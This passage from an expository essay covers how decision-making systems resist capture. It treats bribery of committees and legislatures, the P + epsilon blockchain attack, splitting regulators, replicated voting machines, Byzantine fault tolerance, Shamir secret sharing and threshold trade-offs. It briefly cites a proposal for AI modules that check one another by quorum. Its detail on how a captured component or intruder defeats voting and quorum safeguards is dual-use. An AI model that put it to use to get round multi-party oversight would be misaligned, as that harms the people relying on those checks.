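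She must also see how everyone voted to know whose vote was pivotal, and a secret ballot prevents this. She can still promise money if the proposal passes, but she then has to offer two members slightly more than the 10 each would lose, so that they really want it to pass. This raises her total cost from 0.03 to just over 20, so the costs of winning over each member add up again.

A briber who knows how many votes each side received, but not who cast them, can recover some of her advantage by tying payments to the count. Such schemes are complicated and work only if everyone knows about them. Dal Bó remarks that rigging a general election this way would probably require advertising the bribes in the mass media.

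Secrecy has a drawback in a legislature, where constituents may want to punish a bad vote. Suppose that a seat is worth *s* to each of three members, on top of the 10 that each loses if the proposal passes. When votes are public, the briber can use pivotal offers to avoid paying for the 10, but she must pay all three members for the seats they will lose, which costs 3*s*. If it is cheaper, she can instead buy two members outright for 2(10 + *s*). When votes are secret, constituents cannot tell who sold out. Dal Bó assumes that they remove everyone, which makes the price 2(10 + *s*).

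If a seat is worth 4, public voting cuts the price of capture from 28 to 12. If a seat is worth 20 or more, the price is the same either way, and public voting also lets constituents keep the honest members. Dal Bó concludes that general elections need secret ballots, because ordinary voters answer to nobody, while legislatures can vote in public if constituents watch closely and can recognise a bad vote. Those conditions are demanding. A government can also win constituents over by promising their districts public projects on pivotal terms, so that they want their representative to vote yes.

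Another defence is to let members change the voting rule after they hear the offers. Dal Bó considers a committee of three that can switch to unanimity by a secret vote. If any one member can force the switch, capture costs the full 30. If two must vote for it, capture costs about 20. If all three must, the briber needs to pay only one member to prevent the switch, which costs about 10. The strongest version gives every member a veto, and Dal Bó doubts a real committee could get much done that way.

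### Why a briber buys more votes than she needs

A pivotal offer is hard to explain quickly. A simpler offer promises a fixed sum for a yes vote, whatever the others do. When everyone's loss is known, Dal Bó puts the price of such offers at 20, the same as under a secret ballot. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, found that the price can be much lower if members do not know how strongly their colleagues object. This holds even though they assume that the briber insists on certain success and that members settle on the voting pattern most likely to defeat her.

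In a variant of the three-neighbours example, each neighbour would lose between 0 and 10 from the sale, with every amount equally likely and known only to him. If the developer bribes two of them, each knows that the sale needs his vote whenever the other accepts. A neighbour who would lose nearly 10 will refuse a much smaller bribe, so to be sure of both votes the developer must offer 10 to each, or 20 in total.

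If she bribes all three, each can expect that his vote may not matter. Measure losses as fractions of 10, and suppose that each neighbour votes yes if his loss is below some cutoff *v*. A vote is pivotal when exactly one of the other two votes yes, which happens with probability 2*v*(1 − *v*). A neighbour whose loss is exactly *v* therefore expects a yes vote to cost him

*v* × 2*v*(1 − *v*) = 2*v*²(1 − *v*).

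Resistance can last only if the bribe equals this cost at some cutoff. The cost is highest at *v* = 2/3, where it is 8/27. If the developer offers slightly more than 8/27 of 10, or about 2.96, no cutoff is stable and everyone votes yes. She then pays about 8.9 for all three votes, less than half the price of two bribes at 10 each.

In general, if a proposal needs *m* votes, the cheapest set of bribes numbers at least 3*m*/2 − 1, or covers the whole committee if it has fewer members than that. Each extra bribe is one more payment, but it also makes every member less likely to be pivotal and so lowers all the other payments. For a large committee whose members lose nearly equal amounts, the approximation that Louis-Sidois and Musolff use makes the total cost of bribing *k* members roughly proportional to

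√(*k*³ / (*k* − *m*)),

which is smallest when *k* is one and a half times *m*. With 50 votes needed, 75 bribes cost about 12 per cent less than 60 bribes and 8 per cent less than 100. The more the members' losses vary, the more of them it pays to bribe. When losses are spread evenly from 0 to 10, it pays to bribe everybody.

Their formulas give these prices for small committees with that even spread:

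| Members | Yes votes needed | Cheapest total price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 3 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 16.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 6 | 4 | 13.2 |

Bribing a single official with the same range of possible losses would cost 10. Bribing a committee of three that decides by majority costs less, and a committee of five costs about the same. Adding members without raising the threshold lowers the price, because the briber can make more members' votes unnecessary. Doubling both the threshold and the membership, from two of three to four of six, raises the price by only about half, while requiring unanimity raises it much more.

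Large committees are even cheaper to capture when members vote one after another, as in a roll call, because early voters take the money and rely on later ones to reject the proposal. In the model, the price of buying a simple majority then never rises above 20, however many members there are. In a committee of three, though, voting in turn raises the price from 8.9 to 15.

Whether a varied membership makes a committee more expensive to bribe depends on the voting threshold. Louis-Sidois and Musolff's *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (2019) identifies two opposite effects. When members differ more in how strongly they object to the briber's proposal, they find it harder to coordinate their resistance, which lowers the price. But some of them are also likely to object very strongly, which raises it. Under a demanding majority rule the second effect is stronger, because there are too few members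 beyond the required number for the briber to exploit. The paper therefore recommends members with different backgrounds together with a supermajority requirement. Without the supermajority, variety could make the committee cheaper to bribe. The model covers only differences in how strongly members object, and leaves out the differences between incompatible bodies in what it takes to win them over at all.

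These savings require the briber to make her offers in public. If she approaches members privately, each suspects that she has bribed only as many people as she needs, which would make his vote decisive, so the price for the three neighbours returns to 20. The savings can also disappear when members have nearly equal losses. If each neighbour loses exactly 10, three bribes totalling 15 suffice as long as all three behave alike. But if one takes the money and the other two refuse, the offer fails, and the developer must then pay 20.

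The 2019 paper's real-life example is Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader whom prosecutors repeatedly failed to convict. According to a former associate, Ed Partin, Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as possible, offered them surprisingly little, and continued after one juror had reported an attempted bribe. The model predicts this pattern of many small, barely hidden bribes. But a federal jury must be unanimous to convict, so Hoffa needed only one juror to block a conviction. He may have approached several simply in case some refused.

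### The same attack on a blockchain

Dal Bó's briber has trouble making people believe her and finding out how they voted. A blockchain, a shared public ledger that many computers maintain, can solve both problems. Votes on it are often public, and a program can hold the briber's money and pay it out automatically. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described this danger in January 2015 in "The P + epsilon Attack" and credited the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller.

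The target is a scheme in which users vote on a fact, such as yesterday's price of an asset. Everyone who votes with the majority gets a reward P, and the others get nothing. As long as users expect one another to vote honestly, they can expect to earn the reward by voting honestly too.

Suppose voters earn 10 for choosing the winning answer. An attacker promises 11 to anyone who votes for a false answer, but only if the true answer wins (the extra 1 is the epsilon in the attack's name). A voter who expects the others to be honest earns 11 by lying instead of 10, and one who expects them to lie earns 10 by lying instead of nothing. Lying pays better in both cases, so everyone lies, the false answer wins, and the attacker owes nothing.

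The attacker still needs enough money to cover the promised payments. With 1,000 voters, the attacker would owe about 5,500 if the false answer narrowly lost, and voters will want proof that the money is available. If the false answer wins, the attacker keeps all of it. Voters who own the system's currency might lose heavily if a false result destroyed confidence in it, but that does not deter a voter who expects his single vote to change nothing.

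### A second chamber

The bribers discussed so far had no competitors. Dal Bó notes that capture stops being free when several bribers can make offers, although it can survive if entering the contest costs a rival even a little. *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* (Myerson and Diermeier, 1999) uses an older model of vote buying in which one lobbyist pays legislators to pass a bill and an opponent then tries to buy enough votes to defeat it.

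Suppose the opponent of a bill would spend up to 10 to defeat it. In a large chamber that decides by majority, the bill's supporter must spend 20, spread over all the members, so that winning back half of them would cost the opponent 10. A second chamber gives the opponent another place to defeat the bill, so the supporter must spend 20 there too, for a total of 40. If a president can also veto the bill, the supporter must pay that one person 10, which brings the total to 50.

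A second chamber raises the price of a law directly, and may also raise it by changing the rules inside each chamber. Legislators in the model want lobbyists' money, and a chamber can raise its own price by adopting a supermajority rule or giving some of its members vetoes. If it is the only chamber, going from 20 to 40 doubles what a bill costs, and lobbyists will give up on many bills. If another chamber and a president already take 30 between them, the same change raises the total from 50 to 70, and lobbyists give up on fewer bills. Myerson and Diermeier found that a second chamber or a presidential veto encourages a chamber to adopt these internal hurdles, while a single chamber has reason to hand power to a leader.

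Whether the costs add up depends largely on the opponent. A lone briber who makes pivotal offers can make them in both chambers. If the proposal passes each with votes to spare, no legislator is pivotal, and the second chamber adds very little to the total cost of the bribes. A president's veto is harder to get around, because it blocks the proposal whenever both chambers have agreed but lack the votes to override it. For a designer worried about pivotal bribes, the useful number is the number of people who can each stop a decision alone, which may be quite different from the number of bodies.

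A second chamber can make a legislature cheaper to capture when a deadline is near. In Facchini and Testa's *Corruption and Bicameral Reforms* (2016), a lobby bargains with legislators who would like to pass a clean version of a bill but would accept an expensive one over nothing. With a single chamber, the majority can refuse the lobby's terms, meet again and pass the clean version. With two chambers and few sessions left, a refusal may mean that no bill passes, so the legislators settle for less from the lobby. As anecdotal support, Facchini and Testa point to American state budgets, where the threat of a government shutdown helps well-connected organisations get their projects funded. When there is plenty of time, they find that a second chamber can help, and that it works best if the two chambers have equal powers.

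Nebraska offers a partial test of whether lobbyists inevitably capture a legislature with one chamber. In 1934 it became the only American state to choose a single chamber, and critics feared a "lobbyist's paradise". Facchini and Testa cite three historical studies, published between 1937 and 1971, as showing that the fear was unfounded, and more recent data that place Nebraska among the least corrupt states. This is good evidence that such capture is not inevitable.

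The Nebraska case is weaker evidence about what a second chamber adds. Nebraska also elects its legislators without party labels, and lobbyists still have to win over the governor, who has a veto, as well as the legislature. Corruption rankings mostly reflect detected crimes, whereas most lobbying is legal. People in a state with little corruption might also feel safer abolishing a chamber. The best test would compare what lobbyists got from Nebraska before and after it abolished a chamber, relative to what they got in similar states.

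### Splitting a regulator

A firm trying to capture a regulator often wants silence more than a favourable vote. An inspector who learns that the firm could afford to charge lower prices can offer to keep quiet in exchange for a bribe. The government can prevent this by paying the inspector a reward for reporting that is at least as large as the bribe, so anything that reduces the possible bribe also reduces the reward the government needs to pay.

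Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that splitting the inspector's job between regulators can make capture more costly, even if none of them cares about the public. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, attribute this effect to the fact that each regulator has different information about the firm and doesn't know what the other has found, which makes private deals with the firm less efficient.

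In a simplified example, one regulator's silence is worth 10 to the firm if the other regulator has found nothing, but only 4 if the other has found something too. A single regulator who sees everything knows which case applies and can ask for 10 when silence is worth that much. A regulator who sees only half can be sure of a deal only by asking for 4. The government then needs to offer a reward of only 4 for an honest report, when it might otherwise have needed to offer 10.

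The firm spends less on bribes in this example, although the second premise suggests it would spend more. Splitting helps because the government can match a smaller bribe with a smaller reward for honesty.

The regulators must make "safe" offers, which the firm will accept whatever its circumstances. Laffont and Martimort found their result robust to the firm's preferences and to the order of moves as long as the offers are safe. The result no longer applies if a regulator gambles, for example by asking for 10 and accepting that the firm will sometimes refuse. The regulators must also hold different information and keep it to themselves. Two agencies that share files, or whose staff meet regularly, may count as a single regulator.

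Hiriart and colleagues argue similarly for separating the officials who inspect a firm before an accident from those who investigate afterwards. Here both can learn the same fact, whether the firm took proper care. A single monitor has a long relationship with the firm, so the two can spread bribes over many occasions, which makes the payments easier to move and hide. A separate investigator may uncover both the carelessness and the earlier bribe. Canada made such a change when it moved accident investigation from its Department of Transport, which had also set the safety standards and run airports, to a new Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The US Department of Energy instead merged the enforcement work of two safety offices, and Hiriart and colleagues doubt that this was wise.

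Splitting authority can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Hiriart and colleagues cite a 1993 argument by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny that a firm facing several corrupt officials pays too much in bribes, because each official sets his own price without regard to the others. If a shopkeeper needs five permits and each clerk demands a bribe, the costs add up, but the shopkeeper pays them. The second premise depends on components imposing costs on attackers while letting honest applicants through.

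### Checks that make politicians cheaper

Persson and colleagues treated the money that politicians take for themselves as pure loss to voters, and found that separated powers could reduce it. In *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) accept that checks reduce this money but argue that politicians who take less are cheaper to bribe.

In one model, the poor are a majority and elect a president who shares their interests but also likes money. A small rich elite cannot outvote the poor, but it may be organised well enough to bribe him into redistributing less. Without checks and balances, the president can redistribute and also take a lot of money for himself, so the elite has little to offer him. With them, the legislature stops him from taking that money. Extra money is worth more to someone who has little, so a modest bribe becomes attractive.

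Suppose a president's satisfaction from money is the square root of the amount he has, and betraying his voters lowers his satisfaction by 2. If he is unchecked and already takes 100, his satisfaction is 10. He needs 144 to raise it to 12 and offset the betrayal, so the elite must offer him 44. If the legislature stops him from taking anything, the elite need to offer only 4. In this invented example, the checks save the public 100 but cut the bribe needed by a factor of eleven.

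Voters might therefore reasonably prefer a president who takes money for himself but is too expensive for the elite to bribe. In the model, this is more likely where the elite is well organised, inequality is high, and the state could tax and redistribute a lot. The model applies to countries with weak institutions, where bribery and other influence outside elections are a serious threat.

Acemoglu and colleagues support the argument with three Latin American cases. In December 1999, 72 per cent of those voting in Venezuela approved a constitution that replaced the legislature's two chambers with one and moved legislative powers to President Hugo Chávez. He gained the right to rule by decree for a year in 2000, and for 18 months in 2007 and again in 2010. In September 2008, 64 per cent of Ecuadorian voters backed a constitution that gave President Rafael Correa control of monetary policy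 and the power to suspend the legislature. In January 2009, 61 per cent of Bolivian voters approved greater powers for President Evo Morales, although his party had lacked the two-thirds of the constitutional assembly needed to abolish a chamber.

These votes show that majorities sometimes give up checks willingly. They are weaker evidence that voters do so because checks make presidents cheaper to bribe. The three presidents' supporters did complain that an oligarchy controlled the legislature or exploited the separation of powers, but Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the presidents did not explicitly make the bribery argument in their speeches. Voters who believed that the elite already controlled the legislature had a simpler reason to weaken it, and others may just have trusted a popular president or liked his programme. A direct test would compare what it takes to bribe presidents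 with and without checks, but such bribes are usually kept secret.

If the argument is right, a good salary might protect an official as stolen money does, at less cost to the public. This is plausible for a president, whose own decision puts the salary at risk. But it may fail for a committee, as Dal Bó pointed out in the longer version of his paper. If members lose their salaries only when the whole committee decides badly, the briber can cover that loss with another pivotal promise that she never has to keep.

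## Redundant machines and how many must agree

The bribery models assume that the voting rule works, so if a committee needs two votes, one vote never carries a proposal. In a machine, somebody has to build that rule, and it is easy to build a system that looks like a committee but can be controlled through one of its parts. The first premise, that no single component can make the system act, therefore depends on engineering details.

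### Copies that vote

Lamport, Shostak and Pease wrote in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that they knew only one way to build a reliable computer other than using very reliable parts, which is to have several processors compute the same result and act on the majority of their outputs. The method is the same whether the copies are circuits in one machine or whole computing centres, spread out in case a nuclear attack destroys some of them.

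Suppose three machines receive an order to pay a supplier. Each runs the program on its own copy of the accounts, and the system acts if at least two outputs match. An intruder who controls one machine can make it output an order to pay the intruder, but the other two will outvote it.

This works only if the honest machines agree with one another. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* explains that the copies, called replicas, must start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order. If an account holds 100 and receives withdrawal requests for 80 and 50, a replica will accept whichever comes first and reject the other, so replicas that process them in different orders will disagree. The output must also depend only on the requests. Two healthy replicas that read a clock or thermometer a moment apart may get different values.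 Schneider's remedy is to have a separate program take the reading and send it to every replica as a request.

If all the replicas rely on one sensor, a broken sensor can lead them all to the same wrong result, so Lamport and colleagues recommended several sensors for any important input. Orders from people raise the same problem. In the Bangladesh theft, the intruders' payment orders carried valid authentication, and ten replicas of the New York Fed's software would presumably all have voted to carry them out. Castro and Liskov, who described a replicated file service in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999), acknowledged a similar limit. A user with permission to write to a shared file can fill it with garbage. The service can check and revoke permissions, but voting doesn't help. Whoever gives the orders is still a single component unless the orders also need a second signature.

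Engineers were studying two-out-of-three voting inside computers by 1962, when Lyons and Vanderkulk published *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*. They simulated component failures in a hypothetical machine of this kind. The Saturn V moon rocket's guidance computer used the design. NASA describes seven modules, with an average of ten voted outputs each, and a "disagreement detector" that alerted ground equipment whenever the inputs to a vote differed.

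The detector was necessary because voting hides failures. If one of three channels has failed and nobody has noticed, a failure in either of the other two can spoil the result. If each of those two fails with a probability of 0.1, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, nearly twice the risk of using a single channel. Similarly, an attacker who already holds one of three replicas needs only one more for a majority. An operator should investigate any replica that loses a vote, but a careful intruder will make the captured replica vote normally until a second one is captured.

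### Separate infrastructure

Schneider wrote in 1990 that physical and electrical isolation makes the failures of separate processors independent. That is a fair assumption for burnt-out circuits, but an intruder with the right password can get into machines on two continents. For systems under attack, Castro and Liskov therefore added that each replica should run a different version of the service on a different operating system, and have a different administrator and a different root password, which gives full control of a machine.

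A fuller list of what replicas can share looks like this:

| Shared by the replicas | What can then reach all of them | What separation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | The provider's staff, or anyone who can give them orders | Different providers, preferably under different governments |
| Power | One blackout or one switch | Separate sites and supplies |
| Network | Whoever can cut or delay traffic on the common link | Separate routes and carriers |
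| Operators | One bribed, threatened or careless administrator | Different people with different employers |
| Credentials | A thief with one password, or with the email account that resets it | Separate accounts, including those used for recovery |
| Software supply | Whoever can slip code into one update | Different suppliers, or at least different update dates |

The first line and the last three need particular care, because a hosting provider, an administrator, a stolen password or a bad update can make the replicas do what an attacker wants. Power cuts and network failures mostly block the system, but some replicated systems expel members that respond too slowly. Castro and Liskov pointed out that an attacker can delay honest replicas until the others take them for faulty and exclude them, which is usually easier than breaking into them. Each time an honest replica is excluded, the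 compromised replicas hold a larger share of the votes.

Running the copies need not be slow. In Castro and Liskov's tests, the replicated file service was only 3 per cent slower than an ordinary one. Most of the expense probably comes from keeping the copies separate, which means paying for several teams, suppliers and sites, and maintaining each new arrangement. This makes it tempting to buy three machines and put one person in charge of them all, which would remove much of the separation.

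### The device that counts the votes

Three well-separated replicas may still send their outputs to a single voter, a small program or circuit that compares them and selects which one to pass on. An attacker who controls the voter does not need to control any of the replicas.

The earlier calculation gave a two-of-three system a 0.028 probability of compromise when each replica had a probability of 0.1. It left out the voter. If the voter also has a 0.1 probability of compromise, the attacker fails only when both the voter and the replicas hold, so the probability that the attacker succeeds is

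1 − (0.9 × 0.972) = 0.125.

This is worse than using one machine with no voter. The three replicas improve on a single machine only if the voter's probability of compromise is below about 0.074. Such designs can work mainly because a voter can be much simpler than the machines it compares, which makes it easier to inspect and protect.

Another answer is to have no central voter and to count the votes where the result takes effect, so that no device in between can change it. In Castro and Liskov's system, the replicas reply separately to the user's machine, which compares the signed replies itself. An intruder who takes over that machine can deceive only its user. On the Space Shuttle, each of the four main flight computers controlled its own channel in the hydraulic actuators, so three working channels could physically overpower a faulty one.

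### Byzantine faults

A component that stops is fairly easy to handle because the others can carry on without it. A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a component may behave in any way, including sending different information to different components. The name comes from a story Lamport and colleagues used to explain it, in which the generals of a Byzantine army surround a city and can communicate only by messenger.

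In the smallest version, a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and any one of the three may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal they must do what he ordered. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who is ordered to retreat has to retreat, so a treacherous commander can split the army by sending the two lieutenants different orders.

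Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what the commander told them, and each acts on the majority of the three reports he has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are honest, so they end up with the same three reports and reach the same decision.

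The army needs at least 3*m* + 1 generals to cope with *m* traitors. If a smaller army had a method that worked, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of a third of that army. That would solve the three-general problem, which has no solution.

Signatures that nobody can forge change the result, because Lieutenant 1 could then demand to see the signed order to retreat. Lamport and colleagues showed that such signatures make agreement possible with any number of traitors, but their method assumes a known limit on how long messages take. The internet guarantees no such limit, so a silent machine may be dead, hostile or just slow, and agreement again requires more than three times as many machines as traitors, even with signed messages.

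Castro and Liskov give the reason. Suppose that up to *f* of *n* replicas are faulty. The system can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, because the faulty ones may never answer. The silent replicas may be honest but slow, however, in which case *f* of the replies that did arrive came from faulty replicas. The honest replies then number *n* − 2*f*, and they must outnumber the faulty ones:

*n* − 2*f* > *f*, so *n* > 3*f*.

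The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 3*f* + 1.

With *f* = 1, that means four machines, and a decision needs the support of any three, which engineers call a quorum. If the machines are A, B, C and D, the possible quorums are ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. Any two quorums share at least two machines, because 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. Only one machine can be faulty, so at least one of the shared machines is not faulty, and a machine that is not faulty never supports two conflicting decisions.

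Suppose an intruder controls D and wants to spend the same money twice. Through D, the intruder tells A that the group is paying Alice and tells B that it is paying Bob. If A, C and D approve the payment to Alice, the payment to Bob needs A or C as well as B and D. Both A and C are already committed to paying Alice, so the payment to Bob fails. With three machines, the system could wait for only two of them. The quorums AC and BC would have just C in common, so an intruder who controlled C could get both payments approved.

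deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, use the four-machine case to explain how several AI models could check one another. They also describe a robot with five such modules, one of them possibly faulty, which would act after three or four had signed off. Three approvals are enough to stop one bad module from issuing a command alone. But two groups of three may share only one of the five, and if that one is faulty the groups can approve conflicting commands. The safe number is four.

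Schneider requires only 2*t* + 1 replicas to survive *t* Byzantine faults, or three for one fault, because he counts only the replicas needed to outvote faulty outputs. Three are enough for that once every honest replica has processed the same requests in the same order. The fourth machine is needed to agree on those requests and their order.

### Sharing a secret

Many systems have a secret to protect, such as the key that signs payments. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open, and there are 462 such groups. Each scientist has to carry 252 keys, one for each group that excludes them.

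Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of padlocks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general *k* points determine a curve of degree *k* − 1. The owner encodes the secret as the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, gives each person one other point, and destroys the original. Any *k* people can then reconstruct the curve and read off the secret.

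A 2-of-3 scheme needs only a line. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so that 14 becomes 3 and −8 also becomes 3. Let the secret be 5, and suppose that a random draw from 0 to 10 gives a slope of 3. The line is

*y* = 5 + 3*x* (mod 11).

At *x* = 1 the height is 8. At *x* = 2 it is 11, which becomes 0, and at *x* = 3 it is 14, which becomes 3. The three shares are therefore (1, 8), (2, 0) and (3, 3).

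Suppose the first two holders meet. Moving one step to the right takes the height from 8 to 0, so the slope is −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Moving one step back from the first point gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. The second and third holders get the same answer. Their slope is 3 − 0 = 3, and moving two steps back from (2, 0) gives 0 − 6 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11.

The first holder knows only that the line passes through (1, 8). If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8. If it were 5, the slope would be 3, and if it were 10, the slope would be −2, which is 9 modulo 11. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so the share doesn't narrow down the secret at all, however much computing power its holder has. If a password were cut in half instead, each half would make the rest easier to guess.

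The scheme keeps the secret private but doesn't stop holders from lying about their shares. If the second holder claims to have (2, 1) instead of (2, 0), the first two shares produce a secret of 4, and nothing in the calculation reveals the lie. Adding the third share reveals it, because the three points are no longer on one line, but doesn't identify the liar.

Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share, and a machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. A dishonest executive needs two accomplices. Shamir thought the machine needed no protection against inspection because it stores no secret. But it briefly holds the whole key, and someone who had tampered with it could keep a copy. Threshold signatures remove this weak point. Each holder uses a share to compute part of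 a signature, and the parts combine into a valid signature without anyone assembling the key.

Shamir also suggested giving important people more shares. If a signature requires three shares, and the president has three, each vice-president two and each other executive one, the president can sign alone. This is convenient, but an attacker then needs to steal only the president's card. Keeping several shares in one safe has the same effect.

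### Two keys and one order

The two-person rule for American nuclear weapons physically divides control between two people. When a launch order reaches the two officers in a Minuteman missile control centre, both must check it against a code sealed in a safe. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. They must then turn two launch keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A second centre has to do the same before any missile launches.

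This is a strong defence against a rogue officer, but the president can give the order alone. Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer in the 1970s, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. The system has several components if the danger is an unauthorised launch but only one if it is the president, so whether the first premise holds can depend on which attack the designer has in mind.

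### How many to seize and how many to block

In a system with a threshold of *k* of *n*, an attacker must control *k* components to seize it. To block it, the attacker has to leave fewer than *k* willing to act. After the attacker has taken *b* components, *n* − *b* remain, so blocking requires

*n* − *b* < *k*.

If *k* of a system's *n* components must agree before it acts, an attacker needs at least *k* components to seize the system and at least *n* − *k* + 1 to block it. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so if *n* stays the same, raising one lowers the other by the same amount. The designer can raise both only by adding components.

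The table gives both counts for several rules and extends the earlier calculation, in which each component independently has a 0.1 chance of compromise.

| Rule | Needed to seize | Needed to block | Chance of seizure | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.271 | 0.001 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

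The 2-of-3 and 5-of-9 rules each protect equally well against seizure and blocking. Moving from 2 of 3 to 5 of 9 makes both about thirty times less likely, but only if all nine components are really independent, and finding nine such components is far harder than finding three. The 3-of-3 rule needs only a third as many components as 5 of 9 and protects against seizure almost as well, but it is far easier to block.

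Byzantine faults can reduce the number of machines an intruder must capture to do serious damage. In the four-machine payment system, a decision needs three approvals, but an intruder who controls only C and D can get two conflicting payments approved. A, C and D approve the payment to Alice, while B, C and D approve the payment to Bob. The figure *k* holds only where each component must show the same vote to all its partners, as when everyone signs the same sheet of paper.

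A system that requires every component to agree can deadlock even without an attacker. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held its annual election with Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three parts. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes the association's announcement that obtaining the result was "technically impossible". The association had to void the election and hold it again.

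The rule was meant to prevent two trustees from working out the result or reading individual votes between them. heise online's *WTF* observed that such collusion had seemed a much greater risk to a group of professional cryptographers than locking themselves out. For the new election they chose 2 of 3, which survives one lost key but gives up that protection, since any two trustees can now decrypt. One of Schneier's readers suggested 3 of 5 instead. By the formula, it would take three trustees to collude and three lost keys to cause a deadlock, so 3 of 5 would be better than 2 of 3 on both counts, though it would require two more trustees.

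Nobody caused this failure on purpose, and it was fairly easy to repair. In a parliament or a company, a member with a veto can block decisions deliberately. Shamir warned that a veto for every member "can paralyze the activities of the group", and recommended choosing *k* and *n* so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can stop it. A member who can block everything can also demand concessions in return for consent, so an attacker who holds one component of a body that requires unanimity gains some influence over its decisions, though less than by seizing the whole body. A body that keeps deadlocking will also come under pressure to create an emergency procedure that needs fewer signatures, which attackers can use too.

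### Integrity and availability

"Redundancy" can refer to two arrangements with opposite effects on capture. Redundancy for integrity adds components that must agree before the system acts, like a second lock on a door. Redundancy for availability adds components that can each do the job if the others fail or refuse, like a second door to a house.

The right choice depends on which failures the designer fears. Schneider showed that if machines can fail only by stopping, and the others can detect it, then *t* + 1 replicas survive *t* failures. The system can use the output of any replica, because every output that arrives is correct. But this is the worst possible rule against an attacker who can make a machine produce false outputs, because the attacker needs only one replica and each added replica is another target. In the table, the 1-of-3 system faces a 0.271 chance of seizure, compared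 with 0.1 for a single machine. Shamir noted the same drawback in making spare copies of a secret key, which guards against loss but increases the danger of a breach.

Product descriptions often confuse components that must agree with components that back each other up. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends running identical AI components and accepting a result only when they agree. Its examples include the two chips in Tesla's Autopilot computer, which it describes as deciding by consensus, and the redundant braking and steering in Waymo's cars. But a second braking system is normally there to stop the car when the first fails, and it would be of little use if both had to agree.

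Institutions also have spare components, usually deputies. On 20 October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. Robert Bork, the third in line, then carried out the order. A line of succession lets a department function when its head is ill or absent, but it also lets a president get an order carried out if just one official in the line complies. Nixon gained little, because public anger forced him to accept another special prosecutor.

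The same number of components can give either kind of redundancy, or some of each. A Minuteman squadron has five launch control centres, and any two can launch its missiles. This rule prevents a single crew from starting a war and still allows a launch if three centres are lost. By the formula, blocking a launch takes four crews, so if three refused an order they thought unlawful, the other two could still carry it out.

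A system can also have different thresholds for different actions. deVadoss and Artzt imagine a self-driving car in which four of five modules identify an object in the road as a harmless plastic bag and the fifth identifies it as a person. The car follows the majority and drives on. A more cautious designer could let any two modules trigger the brakes, so that driving on would need at least four to agree. A single faulty module could then neither stop the car nor keep it moving towards an obstacle that the others had seen. The car in this example would still drive on, however, and would hit somebody if the fifth module was right. Letting any one module brake would prevent that, but then one faulty or captured module could stop the car in fast traffic.

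## Shared causes of failure

The third premise requires independence, which here means that the compromise of one component does not make the compromise of another more likely. The stricter statistical definition also requires that it not make the other less likely. Both definitions are hard to satisfy because components usually share something. Two signatories may work in different cities for different employers and still use the same email provider. An intruder at the provider could then cause a common-mode failure by resetting both their passwords.

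### What one shared cause costs

In the earlier calculation, each of three components had a probability of 0.1 of falling to an attacker, and all three fell with a probability of 0.001. Now suppose there is also a 0.02 probability of some event that brings down all three together, such as the theft of a master password. All three then fall if that event happens, or if it doesn't happen and the attacker defeats each one separately:

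0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.021.

This is 21 times the independent figure. Part of the increase comes from each component being more likely to fall, with a probability of 0.118 instead of 0.1. But three independent components with that probability would all fall with a probability of only 0.0016, so most of the increase comes from the shared cause.

Adding a fourth component that also had to agree would reduce the 0.021 only to 0.0201, while halving the probability of the shared event would reduce it to 0.011. Once a shared cause dominates the risk, removing it helps far more than adding components. The same event raises the risk of a two-of-three system proportionally less, from 0.028 to 0.047, mainly because that risk was already higher.

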